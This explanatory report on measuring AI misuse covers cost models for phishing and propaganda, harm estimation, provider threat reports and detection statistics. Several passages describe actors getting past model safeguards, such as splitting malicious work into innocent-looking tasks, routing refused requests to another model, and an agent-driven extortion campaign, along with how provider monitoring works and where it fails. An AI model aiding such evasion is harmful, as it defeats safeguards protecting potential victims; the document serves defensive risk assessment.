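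| A team | The operation needs several skills or a lot of labour | A criminal group with its own writers and programmers |

How much a fraudster gains from X depends on the alternative. Suppose 100 emails cost $10 with templates, $50 with X and $500 with a hired writer, and bring in 6, 7 and 8 passwords respectively. X then brings in one more password than templates for an extra $40, and the writer brings in one more than X for an extra $450. X is therefore the best choice if a password is worth between $40 and $450 to the fraudster, while templates are better if it is worth less and the writer is better if it is worth more.

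Apart from the difference in cost, a hired writer has to be willing to take part in a crime and might talk about it afterwards, so X can be attractive even to someone who could afford an expert.

Comparisons of actual prices also need care. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a METR analysis which found that AI cost about one-thirtieth as much as human labour on tasks that both could do. That figure excludes the tasks at which AI failed, and an attacker who needs every step to work must pay someone to do the steps that AI can't. They also cite a study which found that automated phishing has a fairly large initial cost but is likely to be profitable in many scenarios, especially for organisations with many targets. A lone fraudster who sends a few hundred emails might never recover that cost.

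### What a usable text costs

An influence operation is an organised attempt to shape public opinion, often through fake accounts. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) compares the cost of paying people to write an operation's posts with the cost of having a language model draft them for people to check.

Let g be the cost of generating a draft, r the cost of having a person review it, and p the share of drafts that are usable. The operator needs 1/p drafts on average to get one usable text, so:

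cost per usable text = (g + r) ÷ p

If a person can write the text for h, X saves money when (g + r) ÷ p is less than h. Rearranging gives the break-even point:

p = (g + r) ÷ h

Suppose generating a draft costs $0.01, reviewing it costs $1 and writing a text by hand costs $5. Generating drafts then breaks even when about 20% of them are usable (1.01 ÷ 5).

| Share of drafts that are usable | Cost per usable text | Saving compared with $5 |
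|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10.10 | −$5.10 |
| 20.2% | $5.00 | $0 |
| 50% | $2.02 | $2.98 |
| 75% | $1.35 | $3.65 |
| 100% | $1.01 | $3.99 |

A model that fails three times out of four would still save money here, at $4.04 per usable text. Bad actors may therefore use a system that scores low, and a high score doesn't guarantee that they will adopt one.

Almost all of the cost is human labour. If the same workers would otherwise write the posts, their wages affect both sides of the comparison and nearly cancel out. The break-even point then depends mainly on how much faster they can review a draft than write one. If they review five times as fast, using the model breaks even when about one in five drafts is usable.

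Musser estimated the real figures from job advertisements and press reports about Russian propaganda organisations. Workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts in that time, at an average cost of $0.44 per post. Based on studies of programmers using AI, he assumed that reviewing was 2 to 10 times as fast as writing. After trying 10,000 random combinations of these figures, he put the average break-even point at 25%, with a 95% interval of 12% to 51%. Most of the uncertainty came from the speed of reviewing. With a model whose drafts were usable 75% of the time, an operator would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, though the interval ran from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

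These savings apply only to writing, which may cost less than running a network of fake accounts. Musser also leaves out quality improvements, such as avoiding the copied phrases and mistranslated idioms that have exposed past operations, so he may underestimate the appeal of AI. But propagandists don't always minimise costs. He speculates that a government department rewarded according to its number of staff might have a reason to avoid labour-saving tools.

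The estimates date from 2023, but cheaper models since then would change them very little, because generation already cost almost nothing. Operators would save much more by not reviewing drafts, which in the example would cut the cost of a text from just over $1 to about one cent. In 2023 Musser thought this was practical mainly for campaigns meant to distract people, where the quality of each post hardly mattered. The most important question for updating his model is therefore whether operators still need a person to read every post.

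### The cost of being detected

A company that runs a chatbot can watch for misuse and close accounts. If the company detects the operator with probability λ on each draft, and each detection costs the operator P, the expected cost is λP per draft:

cost per usable text = (g + r + λP) ÷ p

Suppose that opening a new account costs the operator $10 in lost time and that the company detects 1% of drafts. This adds $0.10 to the cost of each draft and raises the break-even point from about 20% to 22%. If half the drafts are usable, the company would have to detect about 15% of all drafts to remove the saving.

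Musser's propagandists earn much less than the writers in this example, so they save less by using AI and are easier to deter. He estimates that a 4% chance of detection per draft (interval 0.9% to 12%) would be enough to deter them when 75% of drafts are usable. A chance below 0.1% would have almost no effect.

These results assume that the operator's only alternative is to write by hand. Suppose instead that an unmonitored, openly released model produces usable drafts 70% of the time, compared with 75% for the monitored one. At the earlier prices, a usable text costs $1.44 with the open model and $1.35 with the monitored one. Monitoring can therefore add only about $0.10 to the cost of each usable text before the operator switches to the open model. Without the open model, it could add as much as $3.65.

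Musser's estimates show the same pattern. Ideal monitoring of a model could cost an operator up to about $3.5 million over 10 million posts if there were no open alternative. The cost would be under $250,000 if the monitored model and an open one both produced usable drafts more than half the time and the open one did 90% as well as the monitored one.

A propagandist who is detected may only lose an account. A person planning a biological attack could go to prison for decades, so even a small chance of detection might be a strong deterrent. Assessors should estimate P separately for each misuse.

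### Adoption and impact

Cost is one of four factors that Lukošiūtė and Swanda think determine whether attackers adopt an AI tool. They add three that affect how much harm the tool does once attackers have it. The table gives their judgements on two uses of language models: writing phishing emails and answering attackers' technical questions.

| Factor | Phishing emails | Technical questions |
|---|---|---|
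| Adoption: lower costs | Yes, for the writing | No large reduction |
| Adoption: larger scale | Keeps operations scalable | No dramatic increase |
| Adoption: ease of use | Easy to use | Helps people learn, but a complete novice still can't carry out a whole attack |
| Adoption: evading defences | Possibly, through more fluent writing | No change |
| Impact: who would use it | Petty criminals to governments | A wide range, including skilled state-backed groups |
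| Impact: new kinds of attack | No | No, it speeds up known techniques |
| Impact: more attackers | Few, because the rest of the operation still takes skill | Few, because users need technical knowledge |

They also tested how well models answered technical questions. They wrote 100 prompts based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. Each prompt asked for help with one small job, such as fixing a script, and didn't mention an attack. They then checked the answers for key phrases or ran the resulting code.

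| Model | Prompts it didn't refuse | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90% | 33% |

When the researchers stated the malicious purpose openly, the models complied only 64% to 81% of the time. On prompts from another benchmark, which included blunt requests for instructions for breaking into someone's accounts, they complied 8% to 34% of the time. Refusal rates on blunt prompts are therefore a poor guide to how models respond to attackers who ask sensible technical questions. Many such questions have innocent uses, so a model that refused them all would be of little use to system administrators.

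Lukošiūtė and Swanda concluded that this kind of help posed only a moderate risk. That is a reasonable reading of the factors, but they based most of their judgements on argument rather than measurement. For example, they didn't compare how quickly attackers worked with and without a model. Their prompts also left out some stages of an attack, including getting into a network and moving through it.

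The conclusion applies to question-and-answer use of the models they tested, and they warned that automating more of an attack would increase the risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in 2025 to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms. The criminal had handed much of the work to the agent, which changes the answers on cost, scale and ease of use.

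### Did phishing increase?

AI-written phishing appears to meet most of the conditions for adoption, but reported attacks did not jump after ChatGPT's release. They fell suddenly in 2023, which the Anti-Phishing Working Group attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away web domains. The group's counts then stayed roughly stable until the third quarter of 2024.

Phishing fell sharply after Freenom, a source of free domains, closed. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, though they allow that attackers might be adopting AI gradually. This also makes the figures harder to interpret, because a large fall from the closure could hide a modest increase from AI.

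Later evidence of use fits gradual adoption better than no adoption. In August 2023, Google's security researchers described attackers' use of generative AI as very limited. In January 2025, they reported that state-backed groups were using Google's Gemini for many tasks, including writing phishing campaigns and researching targets. Jackson and colleagues take this as confirmation of Google's 2023 prediction that AI would greatly amplify such threats. The reports suggest wider use, but the earlier one surveyed AI misuse in general, while the later one covered only Gemini. Neither report measures how many more people fell for phishing emails because attackers used AI.

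The phishing counts that Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite end in 2024. Judging whether AI has affected phishing since then would require newer counts, preferably with a record of other changes in the same period, such as the closure of a domain service.

### Why some scams are crude on purpose

Better writing may not even be an advantage. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Herley argues that emails promising a share of a far-fetched West African fortune are useful to scammers because most people find them comical. StatsChat's *Why Nigeria?* (2012), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, explains that dealing with people who reply takes the largest share of a scammer's effort. Those who become suspicious before paying waste the scammer's time, and an absurd story discourages them from replying.

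In the invented example below, each reply takes $20 of work and each victim pays $500.

| Email | Replies | Victims | Income | Cost of replies | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 10 | $5,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Convincing | 1,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $20,000 | −$10,000 |

The convincing email finds twice as many victims but loses money, so a test that scored models on how many people believed their emails would favor the unprofitable one. Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggest that researchers should perhaps test whether a model can write suspicious emails that select the most susceptible people.

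The argument depends on replies being expensive to handle. If an AI system handled the conversations for $1 each, the crude email would make $4,900 and the convincing one $9,000. AI could then make polished scams profitable by answering the people who reply to the first email. The argument also applies much less to the hospital example, because a fake login page collects passwords automatically and an extra visitor costs the fraudster almost nothing.

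### From benchmark scores to expected harm

The methods so far help to explain what an actor would choose, but they don't show how much harm would follow. The research organisation SaferAI has tried to estimate this for computer attacks. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, multiply four factors:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

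Modest increases in all four factors can produce a large overall increase. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI raises them by 20%, 25%, 20% and 10%.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 120 | 1.20 |
| Attempts per actor per year | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 6% | 1.20 |
| Damage per success | $100,000 | $110,000 | 1.10 |
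| Expected annual harm | $10 million | $19.8 million | 1.98 |

Expected harm nearly doubles, although an assessor looking at any one factor would see a rise of no more than 25%. The calculation assumes that the average values can be multiplied. If the 20 new attackers are mostly beginners, they could lower the average probability of success.

Murray and colleagues assume that an attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its probability of success is the product of the probabilities of the steps. Suppose that four steps have chances of 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, each given that the earlier steps succeeded. The whole attack then succeeds 7.2% of the time. Making the easiest step certain to work raises this only to 8%, while doubling the chance of the hardest step raises it to 14.4%.

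The researchers built models of nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. They first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, from past attacks and security data. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI system that could complete particular tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking-competition problems, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that companies had paid people to find.

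Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses. They gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, discussed their answers and then estimated again. Each expert had to make about 50 estimates per round, so the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for the other eight scenarios. A computer then drew random values from the estimated ranges many times to produce a range for the total harm.

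For seven of the nine scenarios, expected harm was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI, and higher still with a hypothetical system that could complete all the benchmark tasks. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

The largest estimated increase with the AI of the time was in phishing by amateurs. This is weak evidence against the phishing counts, because the estimate came from a language model playing the role of experts, and neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people.

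### How far to trust the estimates

The human experts disagreed widely, especially about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack. An expert whose guess is far from everyone else's should normally give a wide range. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between this distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. One person's figure for attacks with AI was three times lower than their figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every benchmark task, however difficult.

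The simulated experts' probability estimates were, on average, within 6% of the human experts'. Their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, and the human experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated one. Eight scenarios had only simulated estimates, so their totals could be far too low.

The simulated estimates of expected harm also fell unexpectedly with current AI in two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The researchers attribute this partly to the estimators' view that AI tools would hinder attackers, and partly to the ranges the estimators gave. For example, if nine attacks out of ten cause $1 million of damage and the tenth causes $91 million, the average is $10 million. An estimator who gives a narrow range around the typical attack leaves out the rare disaster,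 so the estimated average falls to $1 million even though AI hasn't reduced the actual harm.

Murray and colleagues warn against basing decisions on the exact numbers and suggest using the results only to compare risks and see their direction. Even this use calls for caution where the direction may come from the shape of a simulated estimate.

Their model also assumes that every attacker in a scenario uses AI with no effective safeguards, and it leaves out any response by defenders. In the four-factor example, if most attackers kept their old methods and so only a quarter of the 98% increase occurred, expected harm would rise by about 25%. An assessor therefore needs to estimate adoption separately, and the cost model and the adoption factors help with this.

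There is no agreed way to combine all this. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), including several SaferAI researchers, report no consensus on the best current methods after holding a workshop with 22 experts. Their earlier work on phishing proposes a network of linked probabilities that includes how often defences detect an attack and how fast defenders adapt. This would fill a gap in SaferAI's model, but every added link needs another estimate.

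Numerical predictions have the advantage that people can check them. In the SaferAI methodology paper, Murray and colleagues write, for example, that a model predicting a tenfold rise in damage needs a review if yearly loss figures then show no effect.

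## Observed use: finding and counting real misuse

A cost model predicts what a fraudster would gain from using a chatbot, whereas at the third stage the assessor looks for evidence of what fraudsters and other threat actors have done with one. Often each observer can see only part of this evidence. If someone drafts phishing emails with a chatbot and sends them to a hospital, the company that runs the chatbot can see the drafts but not whether anyone sent them, and the hospital cannot tell how the emails it received were written. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a similar case, in which users whom OpenAI judged to be in China drafted suspicious job offers to American officials and analysts. OpenAI could not determine whether they sent the emails or anyone replied.

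### What to record

Goldstein and Sastry suggest recording three things about observed misuse: application, actor and frequency.

The application is the specific form the misuse takes. In the paper's example, researchers worry that terrorists will use a language model to devise a chemical weapon, but the terrorists might instead use it to choose the time and place of an attack and to organise their communications. If the assessor records this only as "terrorist use of AI", it will seem to confirm the original worry, even though it is a different misuse that needs different safeguards.

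The actor may also differ from the one in the threat model. The user might turn out to be a state with little expertise in chemistry that other governments could pressure. Actors are difficult to identify, though. Investigators may trace an attack to an internet address without learning who carried it out. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals who used access keys stolen from the company's customers, so their activity appeared to come from those customers. The company also no longer considers an attack's sophistication a reliable clue to who is behind it, because AI lets individuals run operations that used to require a skilled team.

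The measured frequency of misuse depends on what the assessor counts. One of Anthropic's cases involves a Chinese app studio that used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to pose as the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. This case could count as one operator, 20 apps, 4,700 personas or 25,000 potential victims.

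Accounts are an especially poor unit for counting misuse. In the same report, a reseller's account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, while an Iranian actor spread its work over free accounts in 16 organisations. It is better to report the estimated number of operators and the number of victims separately, and to distinguish attempts from successes.

### How cases come to light

| Source | How a case becomes known | Who checks it | What it tends to miss |
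|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring by AI providers | Automated detection, staff reviews, tips from other companies | Mainly the provider | Use of other models, including downloaded ones; what users do with the answers |
| Outside investigation | Interviews, leaked messages, criminal forums, traces left on victims' computers | Editors, peer reviewers and other investigators | Careful actors; often, which model they used |
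| Incident databases | Press reports and submissions from companies, victims or the public | The database's staff, usually from the same reports | Cases nobody reported; routine cases that no longer make the news |

Providers have the closest view of the misuse itself. They can see what the user asked, which version of the model answered and whether it refused. Sometimes they also see the criminals' internal records. In a romance scam that OpenAI calls "Date Bait", the scammers had ChatGPT write daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in the final payment. Their messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify these claims, and scam workers may well exaggerate their results to impress their supervisors.

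In another case in the report, fraudsters posed as lawyers who could recover money that people had lost to scams. The FBI and at least one of the law firms they impersonated issued public warnings about the scheme. These warnings are more convincing than the scammers' own accounts because they come from outside the provider.

A provider can't investigate conversations it doesn't store, and some business customers have "zero data retention" arrangements under which it doesn't store what they send. Anthropic found a platform that used a zero-retention service to give biology researchers access to Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The developers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator was back within days.

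Openly downloadable models leave a much larger gap, because no provider sees the conversations. Sometimes a provider sees only the early part of the work. In Mali, a user whom Anthropic believes to be a consultant for the state intelligence service used Claude to build a system for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the user but couldn't disable the system or see how the intelligence service used it.

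Outside investigators can follow misuse beyond a provider's own service. Goldstein and Sastry suggest that journalists interview threat actors, monitor criminal forums and look for leaked chats or records of purchases from AI companies. They cite a 2020 CNN investigation of a disinformation business in Ghana, which found that its employees worked from phones and shared a rent-free apartment, details that technical evidence alone would probably not have revealed.

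Academic researchers study the criminal market directly. *Malla* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which Goldstein and Sastry cite, examines malicious services built on language models. Such research can cover services that run on downloaded models, and it doesn't depend on what AI companies disclose. But an advertisement is evidence only that someone offered a service, not that anyone bought it, that it worked or that a buyer used it to harm somebody. State-backed groups with their own engineers may never visit such a market.

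Sellers also lie to their customers. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent buyers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. A researcher who relied on the group's advertising would have recorded the wrong System X. Forum evidence is stronger when someone can connect the product to its maker's activity. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), for example, describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who had used Claude and was selling AI-generated ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

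Incident databases collect individual cases so that researchers can look for patterns. Goldstein and Sastry point to healthcare and aviation, where databases often include near misses and harmless events as well as injuries. In phishing, a near miss might be a provider blocking a request or a hospital's filter catching the email. However, the healthcare and aviation databases mostly cover accidents, and a fraudster has no reason to report a crime, unlike a pilot who may be willing to report a mistake anonymously.

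Goldstein and Sastry recommend paying staff to search for cases, classifying cases consistently and letting companies report anonymously to a trusted third party. These measures would help, but the database would still miss whatever its sources miss. Journalists may write ten articles about the first case of a certain kind of fraud and none about the thousandth. A database that records articles rather than separate frauds would then show a burst of misuse followed by a decline, even as the fraud became more common.

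### What the threat reports contain

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much of the available evidence in periodic threat reports, which are mainly collections of case studies. For each of the seven cases in its February 2026 report, OpenAI describes the suspected actor, how the actor behaved, what the model produced and what effect it seems to have had. OpenAI found that using AI didn't by itself determine success, and that the popularity of the accounts posting the content seemed to matter more. Some AI-generated posts received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none.

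OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) covers two groups of accounts, which OpenAI says attracted little real engagement. It gives examples of prompts and posts, but doesn't state how many accounts OpenAI banned or examined, or estimate how many similar operations it missed. Without these figures, readers can't tell how common such operations are, though they can learn how these two groups worked.

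Counting the cases in successive reports doesn't show how much misuse has changed. There were 10 in the June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), seven in February 2026 and two in June 2026. This 80% fall over a year is only in the number of cases OpenAI put in each report.

Anthropic's September report is broader, covering activity from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable and novel it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They are useful for finding new threats, but they don't show what most misuse looks like.

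The report's biology section comes closer to measuring frequency. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable potential for both good and harm. But Anthropic doesn't say how many accounts or conversations it searched, so the count can't be turned into a rate. It also can't be multiplied by 12 for a yearly total, because the same projects may continue from month to month.

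Observed misuse also varies by model version. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, and says its safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to do harmful cyber work. The safeguards may well explain the result, but so might limited access to the models or better concealment of misuse. In one of the biology cases, a researcher studying dangerous forms of bird flu used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Haiku 4.5, two much weaker models. Anthropic believes its safeguards on stronger models had forced the researcher to use these. If so, the safeguards reduced the help available but didn't stop the attempt.

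Google can draw on investigations of computer break-ins, a source that the other two companies largely lack. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) uses evidence of misuse of Google's Gemini models, the group's own research and investigations that Mandiant, a Google business, carries out for victims. Because these investigations begin on the victim's computers, they can uncover the use of another company's model or a downloaded one. But Mandiant's clients are organisations that noticed something wrong and could pay for help, so they are unlikely to represent the small businesses and individuals whom many criminals target.

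Google's reports also describe a change over time. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in November, reported that attackers had begun using new AI-enabled malware in active operations. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that AI was making attackers more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use. This is good evidence that attackers were finding more uses for AI, but "industrial-scale" doesn't specify what share of attacks involved it.

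The largest set of provider data among these reports comes from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matches the activity to MITRE ATT&CK techniques and gives each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat posed by the actor, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact, so working malware can score high even if there is no known victim. The score therefore measures how concerning a case is, not how likely an attack is to succeed.

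About 69% of the accounts used Claude to develop malware or other attack capabilities. Only 6.5% used it for lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from about 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger group of banned accounts because there was enough detail about their activities. That probably favours people who used Claude heavily, so the median number of techniques among all banned accounts might be much lower than the 16 in this sample.

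Guru and colleagues conclude that the number of actors using AI for cyber operations is growing. The rise from 33% to 56% doesn't establish this, because it is a change in the mix of accounts rather than in their number. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise, and it could in principle explain all of it. Suppose that 1,000 low-risk and 500 higher-risk actors are active in both periods. In the first period, Anthropic catches 20% of each group, which is 200 low-risk and 100 higher-risk actors, so a third of the known actors are higher-risk. In the second, a better detector catches 51% of the higher-risk group, or 255, and still 20% of the low-risk group. The higher-risk share of known actors rises to 56% even though nobody has changed their behaviour.

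Some of the change was probably real, since the techniques that became more common are ones attackers use after getting into a network. But Anthropic is now adjusting its detectors to look for the techniques associated with high scores. The next set of banned accounts may contain more high-risk actors for that reason alone.

### Estimating the cases nobody found

To estimate the true number of cases, an assessor needs the detection probability, which is the chance that someone will notice and record a real case:

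estimated total = known cases ÷ detection probability

Forty known cases of misuse imply about 80 in total if people detect half of all cases (40 ÷ 0.5), but about 800 if they detect one in twenty (40 ÷ 0.05). The 40 case files may not contain any evidence of which total is right.

Chance adds much less uncertainty than this. If the detection probability were known to be exactly 5%, random variation in the number detected would give a range of about 570 to 1,090. Measuring the detection probability reasonably well would therefore improve the estimate more than finding another ten cases.

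An outside group could estimate the share of misuse a provider catches by opening accounts, carrying out harmless imitations of misuse and counting how many the provider detects. Goldstein and Sastry noted in 2024 that no third party verified whether AI companies would catch particular misuses. Such tests would need to be fairly large. If a provider caught three out of 60 planted cases, the best estimate would be 5%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 14%. If the provider had found 40 real cases, that would be compatible with a true total of anywhere from about 290 to 3,800. Real criminals may also hide better than the testers.

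Another method compares two lists of cases. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by catching some animals, marking them and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose a provider finds 40 operators and outside investigators find 30, of whom 10 are on both lists. The provider found a third of the outsiders' cases, so if it also found a third of all cases, the total is about 120:

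estimated total = 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120

This works only if appearing on one list doesn't affect the chance of appearing on the other. But investigators exchange tips. For example, OpenAI began one of its February investigations after a lead from Meta. If tips raised the overlap in the example to 20, the estimate would fall to 60 even though the true number was unchanged. The method also leaves out actors neither source could have found, such as a careful criminal using a downloaded model.

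A change in the probability of detection can reverse the apparent trend in misuse. If investigators find 40 cases while detecting 5% of misuse, and later find 60 while detecting 10%, the recorded number rises by half but the estimated total falls from 800 to 600. Anyone publishing a trend should therefore say when the detection methods changed.

### Why more data may not help

Dividing the number of known cases by a single detection probability assumes that every case is equally easy to find. If some kinds of actor are easier to catch than others, they will be overrepresented among the known cases, a selection effect that distorts the picture of who misuses AI.

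Suppose 900 careful actors and 100 careless ones misuse a system. The provider catches 1% of the careful actors (9 people) and 50% of the careless ones (50 people). Careless actors then make up 85% of known cases but 10% of all cases.

| | Real actors | Known actors | Known, with ten times as much data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 900 | 9 | 90 |
| Careless | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Share who are careless | 10% | 85% | 85% |

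The last column pools the records of ten similar providers. The share is still 85%, but the margin of error shrinks from about nine percentage points to three, so the wrong figure looks more reliable. The bias could also grow if a single provider improved its methods only for obvious cases. If it caught 90% of the careless actors, they would make up 91% of its known cases.

Goldstein and Sastry take this warning from a 2023 conference paper by Baram, Vićić and Gartzke on missing cases in records of cyber events. Collecting more data may not solve the problem if the cases that remain secret differ from the public ones. (Goldstein and Sastry write that more data may "attenuate" the bias, but this is presumably a slip, since "attenuate" means reduce.) Data from a source that misses different cases, such as victims' computers, would help even if it contained far fewer cases.

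AI providers do seem to catch careless users more easily. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from the Iranian actor mentioned earlier, but Anthropic's safeguards worked less consistently when the same actor split the work into small, innocent-looking tasks. In biology, Anthropic considers open statements of harmful intent a sign that someone is not very sophisticated, because experienced actors can present the same questions as ordinary research.

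Publication adds a second selection effect, which may work in the opposite direction. Companies are more likely to catch careless actors, but they then report the most novel or serious cases. The actors in published reports may therefore be more sophisticated than those the companies caught overall, and readers may still have little idea how either group compares with the actors the companies missed.

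### False flags

Providers also make the opposite mistake and flag innocent people. This matters because misuse is usually rare compared with ordinary use. Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into categories, catches 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. A provider runs it on 100 million conversations, of which 100 are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
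|---|---|---|
| 100 malicious conversations | 99 | 1 |
| 99,999,900 other conversations | about 100,000 | about 99,899,900 |

Only about one flag in 1,000 is correct. If the provider announced that it had detected 100,000 attempts at misuse, it would overstate the real number about a thousandfold. If staff spent five minutes on each flagged conversation, they would need more than 8,000 hours to find the 99 real cases. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent conversation in a million.

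A second check greatly increases the share of flags that are real. If it kept 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones, staff would have about 94 real cases among 1,094 flags, or nearly 9%. Looking at several conversations together can also help, but false flags don't occur at random. Someone who teaches computer security or does scientific work on toxins may trigger the classifier every day. If false flags were random, an innocent user with ten conversations would have only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of receiving two or more.

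The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes focusing on patterns in threat actors' behavior rather than on isolated exchanges. This suits actors who divide their work between sessions, as several actors that Anthropic identified did, but it can't settle every case. Anthropic concludes that nobody can reliably tell what a user intends in highly technical subjects with both good and harmful uses, and that a classifier can't allow all the benefits there while preventing all the harm.

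A developer can test a classifier only on examples of misuse that somebody has found or invented. If the unknown cases are harder to recognise, the true detection rate will be lower than the 99% measured in the test.

### Two false observations

Even a published case may not be observed use. In August 2025, according to press coverage at the time, the security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. The program used a language model to write its attack scripts. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype for a study.

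PromptLock was a real program, so it was evidence that such ransomware was plausible. It wasn't evidence that criminals used it, and ESET reportedly had not seen it in an attack. It is easy to mistake such a program for observed use because malicious code can look much the same whether a criminal or a university wrote it. A database that recorded PromptLock as observed use should move the case to plausibility rather than delete it. The correction doesn't show that all AI malware is experimental, since Google's November report concerned active operations.

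A 2025 working paper from MIT's business school and the company Safe Security reportedly claimed that about 80% of the ransomware attacks it examined used AI. Security researchers criticised the evidence, and MIT withdrew the paper. The figure should no longer count as an estimate, but the paper's withdrawal doesn't show that the true share is low.

Any such percentage depends heavily on what "used AI" means. Suppose that in 100 ransomware attacks, AI wrote the malicious code in two, helped write the phishing emails in another 15 and did some minor job, such as translating a message, in 40 more. The share that "used AI" is 2% if only writing the code counts, 17% if helping with phishing emails also counts, and 57% if any use counts. The assessor should also ask how the researchers knew that AI was used. Investigators can rarely tell from an encrypted hard drive whether the attacker consulted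 a chatbot, and a criminal group's past use of AI doesn't show that it used AI in every attack.

Before recording a claim as observed use, the assessor should look for a user outside a test and some evidence connecting that user to the AI system. Tracing every article to its original source also helps, because ten news stories based on one company's announcement count as one observation.

### Privacy and providers' incentives

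Better monitoring reduces the privacy of people who have done nothing wrong. In the classifier example, staff would read about 1,000 innocent conversations for each malicious one, and some would contain medical details, legal problems or business secrets. That might be justified to prevent a biological attack but not to catch someone writing spam. Goldstein and Sastry suggest monitoring some applications, users or periods more closely than others, for example around an election. This affects fewer people, but it also makes misuse look more common where the provider monitors most closely.

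Finding patterns across sessions requires keeping the conversations for a while. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that Anthropic now keeps queries to its Fable model for 30 days to detect misuse. A short, fixed period seems a reasonable compromise for the most capable models. However, stored conversations can leak, and customers with strict duties of confidentiality may switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

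Providers also have reasons to publish selectively. They may want to play down misuse that would alarm customers or regulators, or to publicise dramatic cases that make their investigators look effective or support a policy they favour. WDBO, an American radio station, noted that Anthropic's September report came out while the company was planning to sell shares to the public, and two days after one of its researchers announced his resignation over safety concerns.

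The companies' commercial interests also show in their choice of subjects. One of the seven areas in Anthropic's report is illicit distillation, in which competitors use Claude's answers to train their own models. OpenAI's June report covers foreign campaigns against American data centres, which its business needs, including false claims about OpenAI itself. These interests don't mean that the cases are invented, and the companies often include details that count against their own safeguards. But there is more reason to believe that a case happened than that it represents the general pattern.

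Regularly published totals would be harder to cherry-pick than individual stories. For each model and type of misuse, a provider could publish how many accounts it examined, flagged, confirmed and banned, along with the results of any planted tests and the dates when it changed its detection methods. It could do this without disclosing anyone's conversations or telling criminals how the detectors work.

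## Revising earlier judgements with later evidence

Assessors make their first judgements about a misuse before the best evidence exists, so they should expect to change some of them. The last stage may reveal misuse by an unexpected group or in a way nobody tested.

### Kinds of revision

Later evidence can change the estimated likelihood of a misuse. It can also show that the assessor asked the wrong question or used the wrong test.

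| Revision | What calls for it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the likelihood | Someone succeeds whom the assessor thought too unskilled | A criminal with only basic coding skills used Claude to produce ransomware and offered it for sale |
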